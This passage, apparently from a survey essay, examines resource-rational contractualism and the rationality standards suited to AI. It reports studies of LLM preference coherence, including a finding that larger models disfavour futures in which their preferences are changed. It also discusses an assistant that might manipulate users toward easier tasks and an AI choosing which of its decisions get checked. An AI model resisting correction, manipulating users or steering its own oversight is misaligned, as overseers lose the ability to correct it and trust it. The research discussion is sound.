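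In one hard case, an AI assistant needs an old work email to save a project, but the email is in the private archive of Chloe, a team member nobody can reach. Reading it would save a $1.2 million bonus pool and secure everyone's job, including Chloe's, for two years. In the easy cases, breaking the rule would do more harm and benefit only one person slightly.

Levine and colleagues gave each model one of four instructions:

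- Minimal: answer yes or no, with no explanation.
- Rules: identify a few simple, widely accepted rules and apply them.
- Virtual bargaining: simulate what the affected people would agree to with perfect information and unlimited time.
- Resource-rational: choose between the last two methods, using bargaining only if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate.

They measured effort by the number of tokens (pieces of text) the models produced. The table summarises the results for all four models together.

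| Instruction | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower | Very few |
| Rules | Nearly perfect | Low | Few |
| Virtual bargaining | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Resource-rational | Nearly perfect | Usually high | In between |

The resource-rational instruction helped o4-mini the most. It usually led models to apply rules in easy cases and to simulate bargaining more often in hard ones.

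Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal, so that the right answer was to follow the rule in every easy case and break it in every hard one. A model that always followed the rules would therefore have scored 50%. The bargaining instruction also told models to treat whatever the bargainers agreed on as the moral answer, and to ignore other ideas about rights and virtue. High accuracy shows that the models could apply this standard, but not that the standard gives the right moral answers. Someone who thinks the assistant should leave Chloe's archive alone unless she actually agrees would count its "accurate" answer as a mistake.

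The cases also don't distinguish contractualism from utilitarianism. In the hard cases, breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone, so it increases total welfare. In the easy cases, it does more harm than good. A model could get every answer right by comparing total benefits with total harms, without simulating any negotiation. The painted-house experiment is a better test of contractualism because it varies who gets the money.

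### Whether a rule is only an approximation

Some rules have authority because they leave a decision to a particular person, even when others can predict what that person would agree to. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that a colleague would let her take a snack from his desk. She hardly needs the rule against taking other people's things to predict his answer, but the rule also makes it his decision. If she takes the snack without asking, she takes that decision away from him, even if he would have said yes.

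Levine and colleagues could reply that being asked is one of the things he wants, so an ideal agreement would protect it. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever people refuse to break a rule that seems to benefit nobody, we can explain the refusal by saying that someone values the rule itself.

The legal scholar Barbara Fried raises a more general form of the problem in a comment on Cass Sunstein's work on moral heuristics. In morality, we often cannot tell which intuitions are shortcuts to some goal and which are principles in their own right. The intuition that promises bind us might be a quick way to find agreements that benefit everyone, or we might value such agreements partly because they let people bind themselves.

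Other rules partly determine the right answer. An ideal negotiation need not favour driving on the left or the right, but once a country has chosen a side, everyone has good reason to keep to it. Rules also make it easier for people to check one another's behaviour. We can see whether a driver stops at a red light, but not whether she correctly worked out what the other drivers would have agreed to. These benefits would remain even if thinking took no effort, which matters for whether a more capable AI may set such rules aside.

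A rule can also be more accurate than an imagined negotiation, just as take-the-best can be more accurate than more complex methods. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point out that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them. The person who wants to paint the house may think a tenth of the money would satisfy the neighbour when he would want half. She could spend hours imagining the conversation and still get his answer wrong. If she follows a rule against changing people's property without permission, she may miss some good deals but won't make this mistake.

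### Whether the choice of ideal does the moral work

Resource-rationality is a standard for how to approximate an ideal, and the ideal has to be chosen on other grounds. In the ten-token case, someone who wants the largest total should give all the tokens to the second person, someone who wants the Nash solution should split them equally, and someone who wants both people to gain the same amount should give the first person two-thirds of them. Each could use a quick rule that approximates the chosen result. Levine and colleagues say they hope their approach will also be useful to researchers with other ideals, including utilitarians.

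They choose contractualism mainly because it stops one party from imposing its views on the others. But the Nash solution favours people with better alternatives to an agreement. Suppose two people can earn $100 together, but alone one would earn $60 and the other nothing. The solution gives them $80 and $20, because each then earns $20 more than by working alone. In their article on moral psychology, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement can benefit both sides and still seem exploitative, as when a worker with no better option accepts terrible pay and conditions. Mullen and Bauman say a complete theory would also have to ask whether the existing distribution of power and resources is just.

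Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios in which bargaining theory predicts a particular outcome. Over 80% considered that outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that the theory conflates two traditions. Contractarians start from what self-interested people would accept, while contractualists ask what people could justify to one another. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar think we need standards of fairness to explain moral judgements when one side has more power.

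Some of those affected can't bargain. Levine and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't explain parents' duties to infants, who have almost no bargaining power. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that they still understate how many common moral judgements it fails to explain, including judgements about animals and about people not yet born. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Levine and colleagues' response to 27 commentaries, credits the critics with clarifying the theory's limitations.

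These gaps matter more if researchers use the theory as a target for AI than if they use it only to describe part of how people think. An AI built to that target would treat the results of an idealised bargain as correct, including those that most people reject.

One way to avoid exploitation is to change the conditions of the agreement. John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Suppose the two people who can earn $100 have to agree on a binding split before learning which of them could earn $60 alone. Each has an even chance of being either person. A split of $80 and $20 would give each of them $50 on average, the same as an equal split, so anyone who dislikes risk would prefer the equal split.

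Both splits are what rational people would agree to, and both are easy to calculate. One person receives $20 or $50 depending on whether we let the two people know their bargaining positions, and resource-rationality gives us no way to decide whether we should.

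## Which standard should govern AI that can compute more than people

Bounded standards depend on what an agent is able to do, so they become stricter as its abilities grow. For example, someone who splits ten tokens equally because a negotiation would take too long has a good excuse, but that excuse may not apply to an AI that could work out in a fraction of a second what everyone would agree to.

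### Standards that rise with capacity

In the earlier sampling example, each mental sample favours the better of two options 70% of the time, and the right choice is worth 10 units. A person loses 0.3 units for each sample and does best with three. The last column of this table is for an AI that draws the same samples but loses only 0.03 units for each.

| Samples | Chance of the right choice | Net value for the person | Net value for the AI |
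|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.784 | 6.94 | 7.75 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 6.64 | 8.53 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 3.44 | 9.11 |
| 23 | 0.979 | 2.89 | 9.10 |

The AI should take 21 samples. If the person did the same, she would end up with about half of what she gets from three. If the AI stopped at three, as she does, it would be making a mistake. Thorstad accepts this consequence. He compares being able to think for longer to having more money, which can make it reasonable to buy champagne instead of water.

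The calculation has to count everything the thinking uses up, including electricity and the time of anyone waiting for the answer. A slow machine may therefore have reason to stop early when someone is waiting, even if it uses little electricity.

### What extra computation cannot supply

The figures in the table depend on the samples being right more often than not. An AI draws its samples from a model of the situation, and in a large world, where nobody can list everything that might happen, that model may be wrong. Suppose it is wrong in one case out of five, and in those cases each sample favours the better option only 30% of the time. The AI will then be right at most 80% of the time, however many samples it takes. When its model is wrong, taking more samples lowers its accuracy, from 21.6% with three samples to 2.6% with 21, and only better information about the world would help.

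Widespread use of AI also changes the environment that people's rules were fitted to. An employer may prefer the applicant with the more carefully written letter. If the applicant with the better letter turned out to be the better one in eight of ten past comparisons, the cue has a validity of 0.8. Once AI can write every applicant a careful letter in seconds, the validity could fall to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) gives an example from online services. Services built for people rely on requests arriving at a human pace and with human intentions, and requests from AI agents can differ in both respects.

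AI systems are vulnerable to such changes too. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) studied programs that learn by trial and error. They call an action perfectly rational if no other action has a higher true value in the environment where the program is used, and they measure irrationality by the value lost. They prove a limit on how much more value a program can lose in use than in training. Part of that limit depends on how far the environment has changed. If actions come to have different effects, this part grows with the square of the number of steps the program takes, although the actual loss may be much smaller. In tests on two small simulated problems, driving a taxi and walking beside a cliff, changes in the environment did harm and training in varied environments helped, which agreed with the theory.

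By this measure, a program counts as irrational even if it could not have known that its environment had changed. The measure is therefore an ideal standard rather than a bounded one. It is fine for finding out how much damage a change does, but less suitable for judging whether the program made good use of what it had.

### Four candidates

The most demanding option is to hold AI to the coherence of an unbounded agent. The best argument for it is that AI lacks people's usual excuse for incoherence, which is that checking their beliefs would take too long. A person with 3,000 beliefs would need more than 400 years to check every set of three for contradictions, but a computer that checked a billion sets a second would finish in about five seconds. However, beliefs can conflict even when every three of them agree, and the number of possible subsets of 3,000 beliefs has 904 digits, so no computer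 could check them one by one. There are cleverer methods, but the general problem remains hard. The more serious objection to this standard is that a perfectly coherent AI could want anything.

A second option is the AI's own bounded optimum, the best performance that any program could achieve on its hardware. Stuart Russell has proposed this as the aim of the field of AI. Some program can meet this standard, and it becomes stricter as machines improve. Foster similarly suggests judging an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had. He points out that an agent is always deciding how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on a decision, as well as what to do. But someone still has to define good performance, because an agent that makes the best possible use of its resources in pursuit of a bad goal also meets the standard. It is also hard to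 tell whether an AI meets it, since researchers have found the best program only for very simple machines.

Alternatively, we could hold AI to a standard suited to the people it serves, so that it follows the rules a sensible person would. People could then predict what it would do and check whether it had. The objection is that many of those rules are sensible only because people are short of time. A household may reasonably overpay for energy because it has more important things to do than compare forty tariffs. An AI that could compare them all in a second but picked the first acceptable one would be wasting the household's money.

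Under the last candidate, people set the ends and the AI uses its greater resources to pursue them, in ways that people can check and correct. The case for this division is that a person's limits give her a reason to use a quick method, but give an AI no reason to use the same one on her behalf. The main objection is that checking takes human attention, which doesn't become more plentiful when computation does. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each, she would need more than 33 hours a day. She can therefore check only a few, and if the AI chooses which ones, it also decides when it is supervised. People's ends may also be unsettled, as with the three jobs.

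### A party after ten o'clock

Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 PM. One New Year's Eve, a household holds a party, and every neighbour within earshot has been invited and has agreed to late-night noise. A police officer who hears the music and doesn't know about the agreement would reasonably stop the party. An AI that knew about the agreement and understood the rule's purpose could justify an exception.

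More broadly, they argue that the ban is itself a compromise forced by limited capacity. A town can't negotiate every party, so it settles for a simple rule that is usually about right. Such a rule is reliable only while the facts behind it stay the same. If an AI can easily find out what the neighbours want, the town may no longer need to accept the cases the rule gets wrong. The four standards apply to the party as follows.

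| Standard | What the AI does | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of an unbounded agent | Stops the party or lets it continue | Whatever utility function the AI has |
| The AI's own bounded optimum | Looks into the agreement if that is worth the effort, then does what best serves its goal | The AI's goal and the effort of finding out |
| A standard suited to people | Stops the party, as the officer would | The wording of the ban |
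| People's ends with the AI's resources | Collects the neighbours' answers, shows them to the officer, and alerts her if anyone objects later | What the neighbours say and who may grant exceptions |

Coherence doesn't determine whether the AI should enforce the ban, because an AI that always enforces it and one that never does can both be coherent. Following the AI's own optimum gives a good result if its goal is to benefit the neighbours, but an AI rewarded for each fine would use the same abilities to catch more parties. The third standard would end the party even though nobody wanted it to stop.

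The fourth standard does best, though it matters whether the AI asks the neighbours or predicts their answers. Suppose there are 20 households and the AI is 95% sure that each will agree. If the predictions are independent, the chance that all 20 agree is only 36%. At 99% certainty, it is 82%. An AI that can message all 20 households at once has little reason to predict their answers instead of asking.

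Asking doesn't settle everything. A neighbour may say yes because he doesn't want to be the only one who refuses. The ordinance may also give nobody the power to waive it. The AI could then show the council that the rule is doing no good, but it would exceed its authority by ignoring the rule. This case is also easy because everybody agrees. If 19 households consented and one had a sick child, the AI could use its extra computation to work out more precisely who gains and who loses, but that wouldn't settle whether the 19 should get their way. Under the fourth standard, that question goes back to whatever procedure the town has for such disputes.

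The third standard still has a role. Where people need to see at a glance whether someone has broken a rule, as with a red traffic light, the people the AI serves may want it to follow the simple rule. But that would be their choice about how the AI should serve them, and they could change it.

### How coherent current systems are

These candidates would matter less if AI systems were becoming coherent regardless of what anyone intended. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report a trend toward coherence. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders. They then fitted a noisy utility function to each model's answers.

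The fit improved as the models became more capable. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with about a quarter if a model had answered at random. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a survey of research on models' choices, describes a 2025 study of everyday dilemmas in which larger and newer models also showed more stable preferences.

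At least one of Mazeika and colleagues' results points away from ideal rationality. When models chose between $1,000 now and another sum later, hyperbolic discounting described the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. Since this kind of discounting leads to changes of mind as a reward gets close, larger models may be more consistent at any one moment but not over time. This pattern may be fragile, since *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models lacked stable time preferences when researchers tested them with more than a standard questionnaire.

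Later work challenges the idea that each model has a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven openly available models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

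If a model has one ranking and equal noise on every item, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this pattern more than chance could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For many combinations of model and task, several rankings predicted the answers better than one, as if the model switched between rankings.

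This is less direct evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it may seem, because their utility model lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, and unequal noise can break the pattern without producing cycles. But Chawla and colleagues also found real cycles, which no single ranking can explain. One AI model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The AI models they tested were fairly small, so the largest ones could still be more coherent.

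Chawla and colleagues suggest that the different rankings reflect different values absorbed from millions of writers. The factual tasks provide evidence against this as a general explanation. For city populations, one model's answers fitted a mixture equivalent to almost five equally common rankings. Different values wouldn't produce different rankings of city populations, so at least some of these rankings must come from different ways of guessing. Some of the moral rankings could come from different ways of guessing too.

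The results may also depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) found serious limitations in survey-style tests of models' cultural values and argued that researchers should check whether their findings hold when the test design changes.

It is also unclear how much these rankings affect anything besides the models' choices between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used to fit them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low. A panel of language models compared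 the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could write better when something prompted them to. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of goals that drive behaviour elsewhere. The last row complicates this a little, since the models did worse work for the kinds of causes their training had probably taught them to avoid. Some outcomes do affect how well the models write, but apparently not because of where the models rank them.

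An AI that pursues people's ends also has to represent their preferences, and consistency is a problem there too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person and asked what she would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make her indifferent between it and another.

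The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model predicts that she would pay $300 for flight A, which is on sale for $250, and $220 for flight B, on sale for $200. She would gain $50 from A and $20 from B, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A. If the model gives $80 when asked directly how much cheaper B would have to be, no utility function fits both answers. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind, and averaging repeated answers didn't remove them. Two companies that used different types of question could therefore recommend different flights to her. Inconsistent answers can't all be right about her, although consistency alone wouldn't have shown that the model had captured her preferences.

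### Irrationality as a gap from the best answer

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, ask whether a model trained towards the right values still fails to act on them. They define "rational value risk" as the utility of a perfectly rational reasoner's answers minus the utility of the model's. To estimate it, they usually drew 64 answers to each question from models of various sizes.

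For conversations, Qian and He had a judge compare each answer with one that people had preferred, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Nobody knows what a perfectly rational reply would be, so they used the answers of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, instead. On one set of conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.713. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.492, a gap of about 0.22, and a Qwen model with 72 billion scored 0.590, a gap of about 0.12. When the Llama model acted as its own judge, its gap fell to about 0.12, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge.

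Training towards the desired values narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Drawing several answers and taking the most common one, as the person in the sampling example does, also helped. So did longer reasoning, though each extension helped less than the one before.

In mathematics and programming, Qian and He give a perfectly rational reasoner a score of 1, so a model's irrationality is the share of its answers that are wrong. A small model that can't solve a hard problem therefore counts as irrational even if it has made the best possible use of its abilities. To measure irrationality in the bounded sense, we would have to compare the model's score with the best score any method could get from the same model with the same amount of computation. The gains from taking the most common of several answers are better evidence of bounded irrationality, because they show that the same model could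 have done better, though only with more computation.

### Why coherence does not show good values

Suppose an AI has perfectly coherent preferences, and we reverse the sign of every utility. Its preferences are still perfectly coherent, but it now wants most what it wanted least before. So we can't tell from coherence which version of the AI has good values.

Mazeika and colleagues found some of the values in their models alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny any preference between countries if asked outright. These results come from choices between pairs, so the doubts about such choices apply here too. But anyone who treats the improving fit as evidence of real values has to take these values seriously.

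Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models would accept having their preferences changed. They described futures in which the model had come to prefer the outcome it now ranked lower, and fitted utilities to those futures. Larger models more strongly disfavoured futures that reversed their strongest preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't show any current model resisting such changes. Still, if a model has bad values, coherence could make it more dangerous, because the model would pursue those values more steadily and its developers would have fewer contradictions to notice.

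They proposed retraining a model so that its utilities matched those of a citizens' assembly, simulated from profiles based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training examples. The improvement came from choosing whose preferences to copy, and a less representative assembly could have been just as coherent.

### The case against expected utility as the norm for AI

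*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that it is neither inevitable nor desirable for a sufficiently advanced AI to maximise expected utility. Many researchers have assumed that it is inevitable, and therefore that making such an AI safe means giving it the right utility function.

One reason concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent must rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent has job A and prefers it to A−, the same job with $1,000 less pay, but has no view on how job B compares with either. It could swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up worse off than it started. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have pointed out that the agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it won't accept A−, so it doesn't need a complete ranking to protect itself.

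The paper also argues that maximising expected utility can be too hard even for a powerful computer. For example, someone might value a road network by whether it allows a tour of every city below a certain length, which can take impractically long to check. The economist Modibo Camara has shown that, for a large class of utility functions, an agent can't make coherent choices in a reasonable time, so it has to settle for an approximation. We also can't predict much about what an AI will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility, since we can describe even a machine that does nothing as maximising something.

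As an alternative, the paper proposes AI systems that are coherent only within a task. Suppose an assistant can earn up to 9 points when a user asks for a summary and up to 5 when she asks for difficult research. If it maximises its total points, it gains by persuading her to ask for summaries. Giving it a different reward function for each task doesn't prevent this, because it still adds up the rewards. The paper's solution is to give the assistant a complete ranking of outcomes for any fixed sequence of tasks, but no preferences between different sequences. It would then try to do each task well but have no reason to influence which task came next.

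The assistant would still need a standard for doing a task well. The paper argues that this standard should come from the assistant's social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on what each role requires. If a person asked about the three jobs, such an assistant might show her how the answer depends on her weights and leave the choice to her.

Defenders of expected utility can object to the rule that protects an agent with incomplete preferences. Gustafsson would reject it because he thinks that only the options still open should affect a choice. This objection matters less for AI, since a designer can build in the rule even if rationality doesn't require it. A second objection is that the rule makes the agent's choices depend on its history. Two copies with the same preferences and options could act differently because one had turned down job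 A, which could make the system harder to predict.

The assistant with no preferences between sequences of tasks has no reason to manipulate the user, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so by accident. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into AI at scale. It also accepts that a globally coherent AI might be made safe in other ways, such as keeping it uncertain about its utility function.

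According to the paper, most AI systems of 2024 were tools by default and stopped when they finished a task. That claim is harder to make now. Foster describes a growing number of systems that keep running, remember earlier work and decide for themselves when to act. If systems are no longer tools by default, designers who want tools will have to limit their systems deliberately.

### Thick models of value

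*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing utility functions with "thick models of value". A preference records that someone ranks one thing above another. A thick model would also represent why she does, and how her values connect with one another and with the norms she shares with others. The name comes from philosophy, where thick concepts such as courage both describe and evaluate.

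Edelman and colleagues want thick models to do three things that preferences do badly. First, the models should separate values from impulses, fads and addictions. Someone who wants to feel close to her friends may spend hours scrolling through their posts. The platform records this as engagement, its managers see daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. None of these measures shows that she wanted to feel close to her friends. Second, the models should represent shared goods, such as trust within a community. Third, they should help an AI apply a value in situations that nobody had in mind when they stated it.

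Some companies already guide AI with written principles instead of utility functions. Edelman and colleagues think plain text is too loose for this, because it doesn't commit anyone to a view of what a value is. A moderation system told to remove slurs, for example, may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one. But a written document can give reasons as well as rules, and a capable language model may be able to use those reasons. Researchers could test whether a more formal structure would work better. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

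A deeper objection is that someone has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues make the same complaint about economists who remove supposed mistakes from people's preferences, since the economists need a view about which choices to trust. A thick model is an improvement because it makes that view explicit, so people can argue with it. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. But Joe, who takes whichever food is at the front of the counter, might describe this as spontaneity while someone else calls it a lack of self-control, and a model that classifies it as one of these favors one person's view over the other's.

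The example of the person with three job offers shows what the proposal could add. Suppose, as before, that she wants a short commute so she can spend evenings with her father. A fourth job is next door to her home but requires her to work evenings. An AI will recommend this job if it has learned only that she gives a lot of weight to closeness, but not if it has also learned why. A defender of utility functions can correctly answer that the function should have been about evenings with her father in the first place, but someone had to ask her why closeness mattered to find that out. The AI would still need to ask how much pay she would give up for those evenings, and she may not know.
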